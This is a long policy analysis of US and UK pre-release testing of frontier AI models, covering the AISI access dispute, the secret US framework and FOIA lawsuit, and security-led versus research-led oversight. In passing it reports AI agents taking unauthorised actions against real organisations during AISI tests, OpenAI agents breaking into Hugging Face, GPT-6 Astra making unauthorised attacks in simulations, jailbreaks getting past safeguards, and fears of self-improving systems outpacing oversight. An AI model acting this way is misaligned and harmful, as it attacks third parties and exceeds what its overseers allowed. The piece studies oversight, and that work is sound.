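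The claim about existing policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's having helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic launched the model in June. The official may have meant that American agencies always got access first, and that AISI had previously got access before launch as well. If so, the policy denies AISI access before launch whenever a developer releases a model as soon as the American review ends.

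The security argument is better, because a model that can find serious flaws in American government software is dangerous until somebody fixes them, and each extra organisation that holds the model gives spies another place to steal it from. AISI's accident in July, when agents it was testing took unauthorised actions against real organisations, could have added to the worry, although no American official has publicly mentioned it. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security of its tests, describing recent changes and remaining work.

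But Geoffrey Irving, by then AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the companies themselves could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. Anthropic had also given Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. Giving access to one more tester, inside an allied government with close intelligence ties to the United States, would probably have added little risk.

The argument is weaker still once anyone in Britain can buy access to a model, because withholding it from AISI then protects only the special versions that developers make for testers, such as those without the usual refusals. Those versions are more dangerous than the public one, but AISI needs them to find out what the model is capable of.

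According to Stan, Politico got no comment from Anthropic, Bloomberg got none from OpenAI, and the White House answered neither outlet. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model. British ministers avoided a public quarrel. In October, Narayan told Parliament that AISI's tests were needed because Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks, and he did not criticise the Americans.

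### What resumed in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could now give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, which also relays the Telegraph's reporting, Butcher (2026) writes that the change covered Google DeepMind's models too and followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan.

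Narayan confirmed part of this the next day in his statement to Parliament, saying the government had worked with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The effort had run from a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. AISI was now evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

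"Retain" overstates AISI's access, since it had missed at least Mythos 5.1. The test of Gemini 4 Argon is also weak evidence that the dispute was over. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request, so a test of a Google model does not show that either company had started sharing again. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports that Google had already begun giving Argon to selected cyber defenders by 1 October. AISI may have received it before they did, but Narayan did not say so.

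| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 for US organisations only | Anthropic's announcement |
| September | AISI does not get Mythos 5.1 for testing before launch | Financial Times report; AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| By 24 September | ONCD asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back | Politico's two unnamed sources; an unnamed British official |
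| By 11 October | The administration reverses the request | Telegraph report; no public American confirmation |
| 12 October | AISI is evaluating new models, including Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan's statement to Parliament |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI got its access back after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption lasted about 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

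As reported, developers may share models with AISI but do not have to. Nobody has said publicly whether American agencies still get models first. If they do, AISI could again receive a model too late to test it before launch, even without a new request from Washington. It is also unclear whether Anthropic ever gave AISI Mythos 5.1.

AISI's publications do not show whether its access has lasted. As of the end of November, its list included no evaluation of Mythos 5.1, any Gemini 4 model or any model released after mid-October. AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, but it could have received that model before ONCD's request or used a version already on sale.

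AISI may well have tested other new models without announcing it. In January 2026, the government was asked in Parliament whether the institute had seen the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Narayan's reply that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models are being tested. Nine months later he named Gemini 4 Argon, presumably because he needed to show that AISI had resumed work.

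### Testing companies that answer to another government

AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it had always depended on developers' goodwill. The dispute showed that goodwill isn't enough to guarantee access. Anthropic had given AISI its models for years, but stopped at about the time the US government objected.

Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, but the other accounts describe a request, and no legal order has become public. After the June export controls, a request had nearly the same force as an order, because either company would have taken a large risk by refusing.

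The government could probably have made its request compulsory. The June controls rested on the legally doubtful theory that letting a foreigner use a model is an export, and that theory would also cover giving a model to a British government institute.

AISI can't easily get round this by choosing where it works or whom it works with. Its San Francisco office would not have helped under the June controls, which applied to foreign nationals inside the United States too. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which gives Britain some influence over it, but its parent, Alphabet, is an American company with far more to lose from a dispute with the US government than with the British one.

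A tester in this position might be tempted to soften its findings to stay on good terms with the American government. AISI published unflattering findings on GPT-6 Astra four days after Politico's report, which is some evidence that it has not done so so far. A decision not to investigate something would be harder to detect.

### What Britain can offer in return

The most useful thing Britain can offer the United States is a second team of testers funded by British taxpayers. AISI has several times as many technical staff as CAISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and American users also benefit when developers fix such flaws before launch. AISI can also catch mistakes in American tests if it gets access to the models in time.

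CAISI and other testers rely on Inspect, AISI's most widely used product, but it gives AISI less bargaining power than that reliance suggests. The software is open source, so these testers could keep using it after a dispute with AISI. AISI's staff and private tests are harder to replace.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also see an advantage in AISI being outside the two AI superpowers, because it could act as an honest broker on technical questions. A country that distrusts both American and Chinese agencies might accept British findings more readily. Britain can also use its 2027 G20 presidency to promote common standards, which Narayan wants AISI to help shape. On the day of his October speech, AISI published its first view of good technical practice for frontier developers. But the dispute has damaged AISI's claim to independence by showing other governments that Washington can interrupt its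 work.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest it help build a British industry of private AI testers, partly by setting requirements for firms that check AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which already certifies other kinds of testers, could then certify those firms. They also want AISI to work with ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research, to do more research on verifying developers' claims and tracing what AI agents do.

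These are good projects, and a White House request would do little to stop them. But they are a poor substitute for seeing models early. If AISI could study only models already on sale, it would lose much of the knowledge that makes its advice useful to ministers and developers, and some of its researchers would probably leave for places with better access.

AISI could still test open-weight models, as it did with Kimi K3. But those models trail the best closed ones at hacking, so if AISI could test only open-weight models, it would learn about new hacking abilities months after the American agencies, and at about the same time as everyone who could download the models.

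## What the public and legislators are allowed to see

AISI publishes much of its research and some test results for named models, but the British government keeps the terms of its access to unreleased models private. The US government has not published the rules of its voluntary framework or a list of participating companies. CAISI still publishes test results, but mostly for Chinese models.

### An unclassified secret

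Executive Order 14409 classifies the test for covered frontier models and the threshold for passing it. The order does not classify the framework, which is the procedure by which developers give agencies early access, but it does not require anyone to publish the framework. When the White House announced on 3 August 2026 that the framework was complete, an official told Axios that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

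Even the companies in the process have no copy of the final text. Axios reports that officials presented it at the August meeting but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies now rely on memory. According to one source, its definition of a covered model amounts to the government telling companies that they know a new frontier model when they make one. Companies can hardly follow a procedure reliably on that basis, so the secrecy probably makes the government's own reviews less effective.

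Officials also told the companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

The White House did not answer Semafor's questions about its reasons. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports two defences of the secrecy: it protects national security, and the document is still changing. The second defence is weak because agencies often publish rules and revise them later.

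### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. On 1 September it sued ONCD, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. Its *Complaint* (2026) states that the group does not want the classified benchmark or threshold. It asks the court to move quickly because several more models could pass through the secret review before an ordinary case ended.

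In September the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, documents identifying the trusted partners, records of the programme's legal authority, and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House had launched GOLD EAGLE in July without naming any participating company. The administration then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

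The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. ONCD had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists four grounds, some much better than others:

- **National security.** This exemption covers properly classified information, and ONCD claims it for the framework and for the messages naming trusted partners. That is hard to square with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the framework since then, or only parts of it may be classified, but in the second case they should be able to release the rest.
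- **Another law.** ONCD cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. A procedure that the government wrote itself does not obviously qualify.
- **Commercial confidence.** The partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists. This is probably the government's strongest ground.
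- **Internal advice.** This exemption suits a draft executive order from May, which includes discussion with government lawyers. It suits the finished framework badly, because courts have generally not let agencies use it to hide rules they are actually applying, and officials had already shown the text to outside companies.

That draft order is also the only record ONCD identified on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The final order came nine days later, so the public still has no explanation of the legal basis for either programme as it now operates. ONCD listed no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms.

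Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds as of early November.

### What Congress has seen

Protect Democracy wrote in September that Congress had not seen the rules either. On 3 August, five Democratic senators had sent the administration nine questions in a letter published on the U.S. Senate website. They asked which laws officials were relying on, how a company could appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable ability. They wanted an answer within 30 days and offered to receive some of it in a classified annex. One of the five, Mark Warner, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which suggests that even members who receive intelligence briefings did not know how the system worked.

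On 9 September, after that deadline, 28 organisations were still urging Donald Trump to give policymakers the full framework. The conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Center for American Progress both signed the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

Some members of Congress have seen what the models can do. OpenAI and Anthropic met the House Homeland Security Committee in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). At another briefing that month, members saw how jailbroken models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) describes the committee's May briefing on Claude Mythos. Such briefings can persuade legislators that the danger is real, but don't help them judge how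 the agencies are handling it.

Congress also had to decide whether to extend the 2015 act, which protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, without knowing GOLD EAGLE's terms. The act was due to expire on 30 September. Protect Democracy noted that a senior official had said that without it "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

The grounds in ONCD's letter would not be enough to refuse a congressional committee, because FOIA does not authorise agencies to withhold anything from Congress. Once Democrats take control in January 2027, their committee chairs can issue subpoenas. Trump could respond by claiming executive privilege, which protects some communications within the executive branch. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own FOIA request, told Mitchell that ONCD and the other agencies do not have that privilege.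 It may cover their advice to the president, but a claim of privilege over a procedure that officials have already shown to Google would be weak, though the courts could take a long time to resolve it.

### What CAISI still publishes

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a month earlier the Commerce Department had removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

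CAISI nevertheless kept publishing assessments of Chinese models in July and afterwards. This fits the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), in which the White House told the center to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models "as appropriate". CAISI also publishes guidance on how to run tests and analyse the results, but the public cannot see what it found in most of its tests of unreleased American models.

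Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. His office argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek lets businesses avoid unsafe Chinese software. The same argument applies to American models, which American businesses use much more. Publishing mainly the weaknesses of foreign competitors also makes CAISI's results look like marketing, even when they are accurate.

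### What AISI publishes and keeps back

AISI publishes research papers, the Inspect software, a report on trends, and evaluations, including unflattering ones, of some named models. It also published a detailed account of its own testing accident in July.

The UK government withholds three main kinds of information. It has published its general memoranda with developers, but not the terms on which AISI tests particular models. AISI does not publish most of its pre-release test results. Its trends report drew on tests of more than 30 systems, but only a few of those have their own public evaluation. AISI also withholds its private test questions and details that would help an attacker, such as a working jailbreak.

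This makes AISI's silence about a model hard to interpret. AISI may have found nothing alarming, found something it cannot publish, or never received the model. In September the public learned from the Financial Times, not from AISI, that the institute had missed Claude Mythos 5.1.

Developers sometimes publish their own descriptions of AISI's tests, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5, but they can choose which findings to mention. AISI could fix part of this problem by publishing a list of the models it has tested and the date it received each one. To protect companies' launch plans, it could add each model only after its release.

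### Parliament and freedom of information

Members of both houses can question ministers about AISI, and select committees can call witnesses and ask for documents. But AISI's staff are civil servants, who by convention give evidence on behalf of ministers. Parliament therefore learns mostly what ministers are willing to tell it. In January, for example, Narayan refused to say which models AISI was testing.

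Secret findings are even harder for Parliament to examine. Ordinary select committees have no general right to see classified material. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers, can see much of it, but the law setting out its powers names GCHQ and the other intelligence agencies, not AISI. The committee could ask GCHQ about its joint work with AISI. The government could also agree to extend the committee's remit to AISI, which would be a simple way to let some legislators see the institute's most sensitive results.

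Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers AISI because AISI is part of a government department. Parliament exempted another British research body, ARIA, when creating it. If ministers ever make AISI a separate body, as Peter Kyle once planned, they will have to make sure the act still applies.

The act has wide exemptions. Officials can refuse to release anything that came from GCHQ or that a company supplied in confidence. They can also withhold information to protect national security, commercial interests or relations with another country, but in those cases they must weigh the public interest in releasing it. Somebody who asked how many models AISI tested last year would have a fair chance of an answer, unlike somebody who asked for OpenAI's unreleased safeguards.

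American law also allows information requests to CAISI, because it is part of NIST. But a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities.

### Which secrets are worth keeping

Few critics want the governments to publish everything. The 28 organisations accept that officials may need to withhold some portions of the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The main arguments for secrecy support roughly that distinction:

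| Argument for secrecy | Secrets it covers | Secrets it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on a known test | Test questions; perhaps the exact threshold | Kinds of ability tested; who decides; deadlines; appeals |
| Results could guide attackers | Working jailbreaks; software flaws that nobody has fixed | Most overall scores; flaws after repair |
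| Companies share more in confidence | Model weights, unreleased safeguards, launch plans | Rules the government wrote; its legal authority |
| A list of early users would tell spies whom to hack | Trusted partners' names before general release | Criteria for choosing partners; probably names after release |

The argument that disclosure helps attackers is strongest in the short period before a flaw is repaired. Once a power company has fixed a flaw in its software, describing it is useful because other companies may have made the same mistake. Publishing overall scores might point criminals towards the best model for hacking, but criminals can test any public model themselves. AISI reported publicly that Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network, but did not explain how to make it do so.

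Confidentiality is also valuable to developers. In *New AI Executive Order*, the law firm Jenner & Block calls the order's protections critical for developers who want to stop their models from spreading further, including through public records requests. AISI depends on offering similar protections. The US government has less need to offer them because it can take a product off the market. Because it has that power, it owes companies and their customers a clearer account of when it will use it.

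Keeping the framework itself secret could also harm competition. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories warn that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench them.

The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that unreleased models cause, according to Axios. OpenAI chose to publish a 37-page technical report after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It also invited two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They examined about 1,300 records of the agents' activity and published their own analysis the same day as OpenAI's report. The public could benefit from this outside check on OpenAI's account without seeing all the records.

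The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar arrangement for the NSA's benchmark, in which the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the tests. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cyber security, and they do not depend on the developers for funding. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

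Publishing the criteria would take little effort and would not reveal how to attack anyone. Outside assessment would take longer, and the whole review lasts at most 30 days, so the centres should probably check the benchmark itself rather than every model's result. They would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds several of them, but they could still catch a badly designed test. Congress would need to see the results for individual models, in a classified briefing if necessary, to find out whether officials were applying a good test fairly.

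## Security-led or research-led oversight: the arguments

In security-led oversight, intelligence, defence or cyber agencies set the tests for a model and either advise on its release or decide whether it can be released. In research-led oversight, a civilian scientific body tests models, publishes its findings and advises the government. Both descriptions are simplified to help sort the arguments.

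| | Purely security-led | Purely research-led |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Officials with security clearance | Scientists from universities and industry |
| Which dangers | Threats to the state | Any serious risk |
| Who sees the results | People with clearance | Everyone, apart from details that would help an attacker |
| Why developers cooperate | They fear the consequences of refusing | They find the results useful |
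| Who decides on release | The government | The developer |

Neither country's oversight is clearly security-led or research-led. The UK's AISI is a research body, but it has had a security mandate since 2025, keeps its test questions secret and spent a year under a director from GCHQ. The United States pairs CAISI, a civilian office, with the NSA. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forced Anthropic's models off the market, and his department is neither a scientific body nor an intelligence agency.

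The American mixture of security-led and research-led oversight came out of a struggle between national security aides and the Commerce Department, which already had CAISI. In May 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed an evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) takes its title from a Washington Post source's description of the struggle. In June, Executive Order 14409 gave the security side most of what it wanted and left the civilians a consulting role.

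The balance has since moved further toward security-led oversight. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and sometimes slows them down. Donald Trump has also put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Task Force".

### What security agencies know

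Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told a conference in May that it would be "insane" to deny the NSA early access to the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Ted Budd, a Republican, made a similar case in his June letter. The Office of Senator Budd listed dangers including foreign theft of American models and attempts by other states to poison training data. An agency that spies on those states is well placed to know what they are attempting.

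The best evidence for this argument became public only in December. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei writes that they had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a seemingly academic result could eventually expose bank transfers and military messages. The NSA makes and breaks codes, and it knows which government systems depend on which problems. It issued a public warning and guidance on upgrading. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet, though none that posed an immediate threat or affected the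 newest standards.

VandeHei overstates the case in concluding that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models. Transformer credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. CAISI's agreements also allow it to test models on classified systems, and GCHQ lends its experts to AISI. A civilian body can therefore use secret knowledge without belonging to an intelligence agency.

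The case for including the security agencies is therefore very strong, at least for hacking and code-breaking, but the case for putting them in charge is much weaker. Few of their supporters ask for that. Himes wanted the Commerce Department involved too, and Budd asked for the NSA and CAISI to work together. Uren thinks the government should use the intelligence agencies' expertise wherever they have it, but should not make them responsible for all of the oversight.

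### Leverage over developers

When the encryption results alarmed the NSA, the administration asked the companies to pause that work. VandeHei also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which suggests that the two publicly known cases in June were not the only ones. AISI could have made the same requests, but companies could have refused with little risk.

This is probably the largest practical advantage of the American system, but it comes from the president's backing rather than the NSA's skills. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model, and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored its request. The company's reason to comply was the threat of a worse relationship with the government. Export controls, which belong to Commerce and not the NSA, later made that threat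 concrete. A civilian institute with the president's backing would have much the same leverage, and the NSA would have much less without it.

This kind of leverage is also blunt. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused its encryption work. When Anthropic shut down Mythos 5 to comply with the June order, the government's own cyber specialists in parts of the NSA also lost access for a while, according to DiMolfetta.

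So the argument mostly supports giving oversight some force, by law or otherwise. Olaizola Rosenblat would make the American review mandatory. Whether the testers should work for an intelligence agency is a separate decision.

### Speed in an emergency

Security agencies have secure communications, staff on duty at night and long practice at acting on incomplete information. A government would want all of these if a model began breaking into hospital computer systems on a Sunday.

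The American record gives this argument some support. In June the government brought about a complete shutdown within three days of Anthropic's public launch. The NSA warned about encryption sooner than even the companies expected, and VandeHei calls the government's handling of the affair smart and proactive.

But the private conversations about encryption had begun in the summer, so the public waited months for that warning. The affair is therefore a poor example of speed, although some of the delay may have been sensible, since an early announcement could have shown China where to look.

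The June shutdown has a different weakness. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest between Trump's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

Civilian testers can be quick too. AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview within a week, as Marta Granados Hernández notes in an August article for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington. However, AISI could not act on its findings. A research body lacks authority in an emergency, and somebody in government should have enough authority to act within hours. For the routine review of an unreleased model, getting the right answer matters more than saving a few days.

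### What a cyber test misses

The order gives the NSA a benchmark for AI models' hacking ability. Uren objects that AI companies also worry about models helping with biological and chemical weapons, which are outside the agency's field.

Loss of control is harder to fit into security-led oversight, because a hacking benchmark that scores only whether an attack worked could record it as a success. Such a benchmark would give OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra credit for the unauthorised attacks it made in AISI's simulations. To detect the problem, testers must also check whether anyone had told the model to attack.

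A defender of the American approach could reply that hacking is the immediate danger. Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The NSA could also widen its tests. Officials may have begun to do this, since the leaked description of the August framework refers to "national security risks".

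That reply works for loss of control, because an agency that can build a simulated network can also check what an AI agent does there without permission. It works badly for social harms. AISI ran large experiments on members of the public to find out how chatbots change people's political views. Few Americans would want the NSA, whose job is foreign intelligence, to run experiments on how to persuade them. A country that wants to understand those risks needs a civilian body to study them, however capable its intelligence agencies are.

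### Testers who are also users

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August, "We want access to all the models." DiMolfetta reports that a national security directive in June told intelligence and defence agencies to form close partnerships with AI companies and get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Citing The New York Times, he adds that the NSA has been trying out a version of Mythos for testing the defences of American military networks and finding weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

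This creates at least two conflicts of interest. First, an agency that finds a serious flaw in common software while testing a model can report it so that it gets fixed for everyone, or keep it secret for spying. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows for its own use for years, until its attack tool leaked in 2017. Criminals then used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. Second, the agency has a reason to want a powerful model for itself while others wait for it, and its director has the final say on the threshold that triggers the wait.

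Supporters can answer that the two roles are hard to separate, because people learn to judge attacks by carrying them out. Britain also combines these roles in GCHQ, which spies on foreign networks and runs the NCSC, which defends British ones. Kosiba also said that humans would check that the NSA's use of AI complies with the law, but his assurance was about surveillance rules and doesn't address this conflict.

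The encryption affair counts in the NSA's favour, because a codebreaking agency could have benefited from staying silent and it told everyone to upgrade instead. No public evidence shows that the NSA has skewed a model review to suit its own operations. But the Federation of American Scientists has objected that no qualified outsider can check the agency's judgements, and outside checks matter most when an agency has something to gain. Letting a civilian body see the NSA's results and the flaws it finds would remove much of the problem, and the NSA could still run the tests it does best.

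### Political discretion

*AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that Trump's order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. In ordinary rulemaking, an agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and explains its final rule, which people can challenge in court. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray note that the NSA's classified criteria are not open to public comment. After the limited launch of GPT-5.6, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* that officials were now choosing individual users in an "opaque ad hoc manner".

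The Brennan Center gives some evidence of who can influence such choices. David Sacks left his White House post in March, but according to press reports he still got Trump to delay the order, and he dropped his opposition once the review was shortened from 90 days to 30. Some AI developers have made large donations to Trump or to projects connected to him while lobbying for exemptions. The NSA itself went through what the center calls a politically motivated purge of its leaders in 2025.

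These problems are not limited to security agencies. The White House removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI after four days, and Transformer reported that the White House's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. In July the British government announced plans to move AISI into the same office as the prime minister's staff. Politicians can pressure any body whose head they can replace and whose advice they can overrule. A law with published criteria would protect a spy agency's review about as well as a scientific body's.

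Still, favouritism is easier to hide when the reasons are classified. Even VandeHei, who approves of the NSA's work, compares it to "a secret regulatory regime" and could not find out why officials keep it quiet. The risk of hidden favouritism is the most serious objection to the current American system, though the objection would be much weaker if the administration published its rules.

### Scientific credibility

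Granados Hernández writes that governments do not want to rely on the companies' own safety claims or on classified assessments from the United States. That is the basic argument for a research body. A French or Japanese minister can read how AISI ran a test and have someone repeat it, but has to take a classified American assessment on trust.

AISI's findings have also led to product changes. It found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 before the model's release in 2025, and CEPA reports that all were fixed in time. CEPA describes them as flaws that would have let users develop biological weapons. More likely, they let users get past the safeguards on dangerous biological questions, which is serious, though building a weapon takes much more than answers to those questions.

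Transformer compared system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. The cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This fits with the difference in staff and money between the two bodies, but it isn't conclusive, because the developers write the cards and CAISI may prefer to give its findings in private.

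AISI does not publish most of its pre-release results, so outsiders can check its methods much more often than its conclusions about particular models. It is still more credible than a body that publishes nothing.

### Recruitment and breadth

CEPA reports that Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, attributes AISI's success to early political will, freedom to operate, money and top talent. The institute hired from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, which Granados Hernández believes helped the companies trust it.

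The NSA has many clever people among the tens of thousands of soldiers, civilians and contractors at its Maryland headquarters. But it hires only American citizens, puts them through a long security check and lets them publish little of their work, conditions that a researcher with offers from OpenAI may be reluctant to accept. CAISI shows that good people will join a civilian office even on a tiny budget, but also that a government can waste their talent. AISI's own advantage is fragile, since Jade Leung gave up her full-time post there this autumn and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, has left.

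These researchers make it possible to attend to dangers that have not yet produced an emergency. On 29 November AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. In the letter, quoted by The Straits Times, they said the prospect of systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

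Burnham read that warning, which a hacking benchmark could not have produced, to a parliamentary committee the next day. He had AISI publish the letter and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027.

The letter is a judgement rather than a measurement, and a worried letter from a respected institute can lead a prime minister to do more than the evidence warrants. AISI also doesn't cover everything. Granados Hernández mentions METR, which specialises in testing whether models can copy themselves, and Apollo Research, which studies deception. Bradley doubts that any single evaluator could set standards for the whole world. But AISI has clearly covered a wider range than the security agencies so far, at least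 judging by what each has made public.

### Trust among companies and foreign partners

Companies may tell scientists things they would not tell an agency with power over them. AISI has received unreleased safeguards, as well as models without their usual refusals. Granados Hernández lists recent agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The encryption affair complicates this argument, because three companies took very sensitive results to the NSA, an intelligence agency, as well as to CAISI. They may have done so because they trusted the NSA, or because they feared what would happen if officials found out later.

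A better reason to prefer a research body is that foreign partners may be reluctant to deal with an American spy agency. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and the institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Bradley can imagine the institute sharing a warning with China about a catastrophic risk, such as a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon, but China seems unlikely to believe the same warning from the NSA.

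However, trust has not stopped the US government from trying to limit AISI's access to new models. In August Bradley called AISI's partnership with the US government "very robust", citing the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Within weeks the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI.

### Advice that developers can ignore

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire AISI, conclude from that dispute that the institute can no longer count on privileged access. Even Burnham, while warning of a tipping point, could only ask the companies to be transparent and offer them AISI's help. Whether Parliament should make the institute a regulator is a separate dispute, and most British proposals would give the regulatory powers to another body.

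CAISI has the same weakness, even though the US government does have leverage. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has to listen to CAISI, as Transformer puts it, and in June they mostly did not listen.

Supporters of research-led oversight can point out that developers often act on the advice, as OpenAI did with AISI's findings on GPT-5. But fixing a dozen weaknesses in a safeguard takes a company some engineering time and improves its product. There is no public record of AISI persuading a developer to postpone a major launch by months, which might cost the developer hundreds of millions of pounds and let competitors overtake it.

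Voluntary advice works well for problems that are easy to fix. It is least dependable when the only safe course is to wait, which is when a government would most want to rely on it. This is the best argument against a purely research-led system, and better tests would not solve the problem.

### Closeness to the companies

Critics of a research body also worry that its staff come from the companies they test and may want to return. The AI Security Institute's research partnership with Google DeepMind raises a similar worry, because a tester that relies on a company for models, data and joint papers has a reason to avoid conflict with it.

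The companies seem happy with outside testers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". Some of that enthusiasm is surely sincere, but a company risks little by praising testers who have no power to fail it.

Security agencies are exposed to this problem too. Under the June directive, they must seek "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry, and the NSA wants to use the same products it assesses. Commentators also move between government, think tanks and industry. Dean Ball helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan and then, while at a think tank, attacked the administration's improvised licensing. He has since joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. His criticism may still be right, and it appeared before he joined the company.

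Closeness is a reason to publish results and have more than one tester, but it helps little in deciding which kind of tester should lead.

### Those who reject both

Some critics think that a government should not vet models before release, whoever does the testing. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, bases this argument on China's experience. In 2022 China began to require internet platforms to register their algorithms. A year later it added security assessments for generative AI available to the public. Regulators then started to withhold approval until a model suited what the government calls "core socialist values", and the register became a licensing system. Loesel expects an American pre-release review to change in the same way. An administration could first ask for guardrails against cyber weapons and later question why a model disagrees with federal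 policy.

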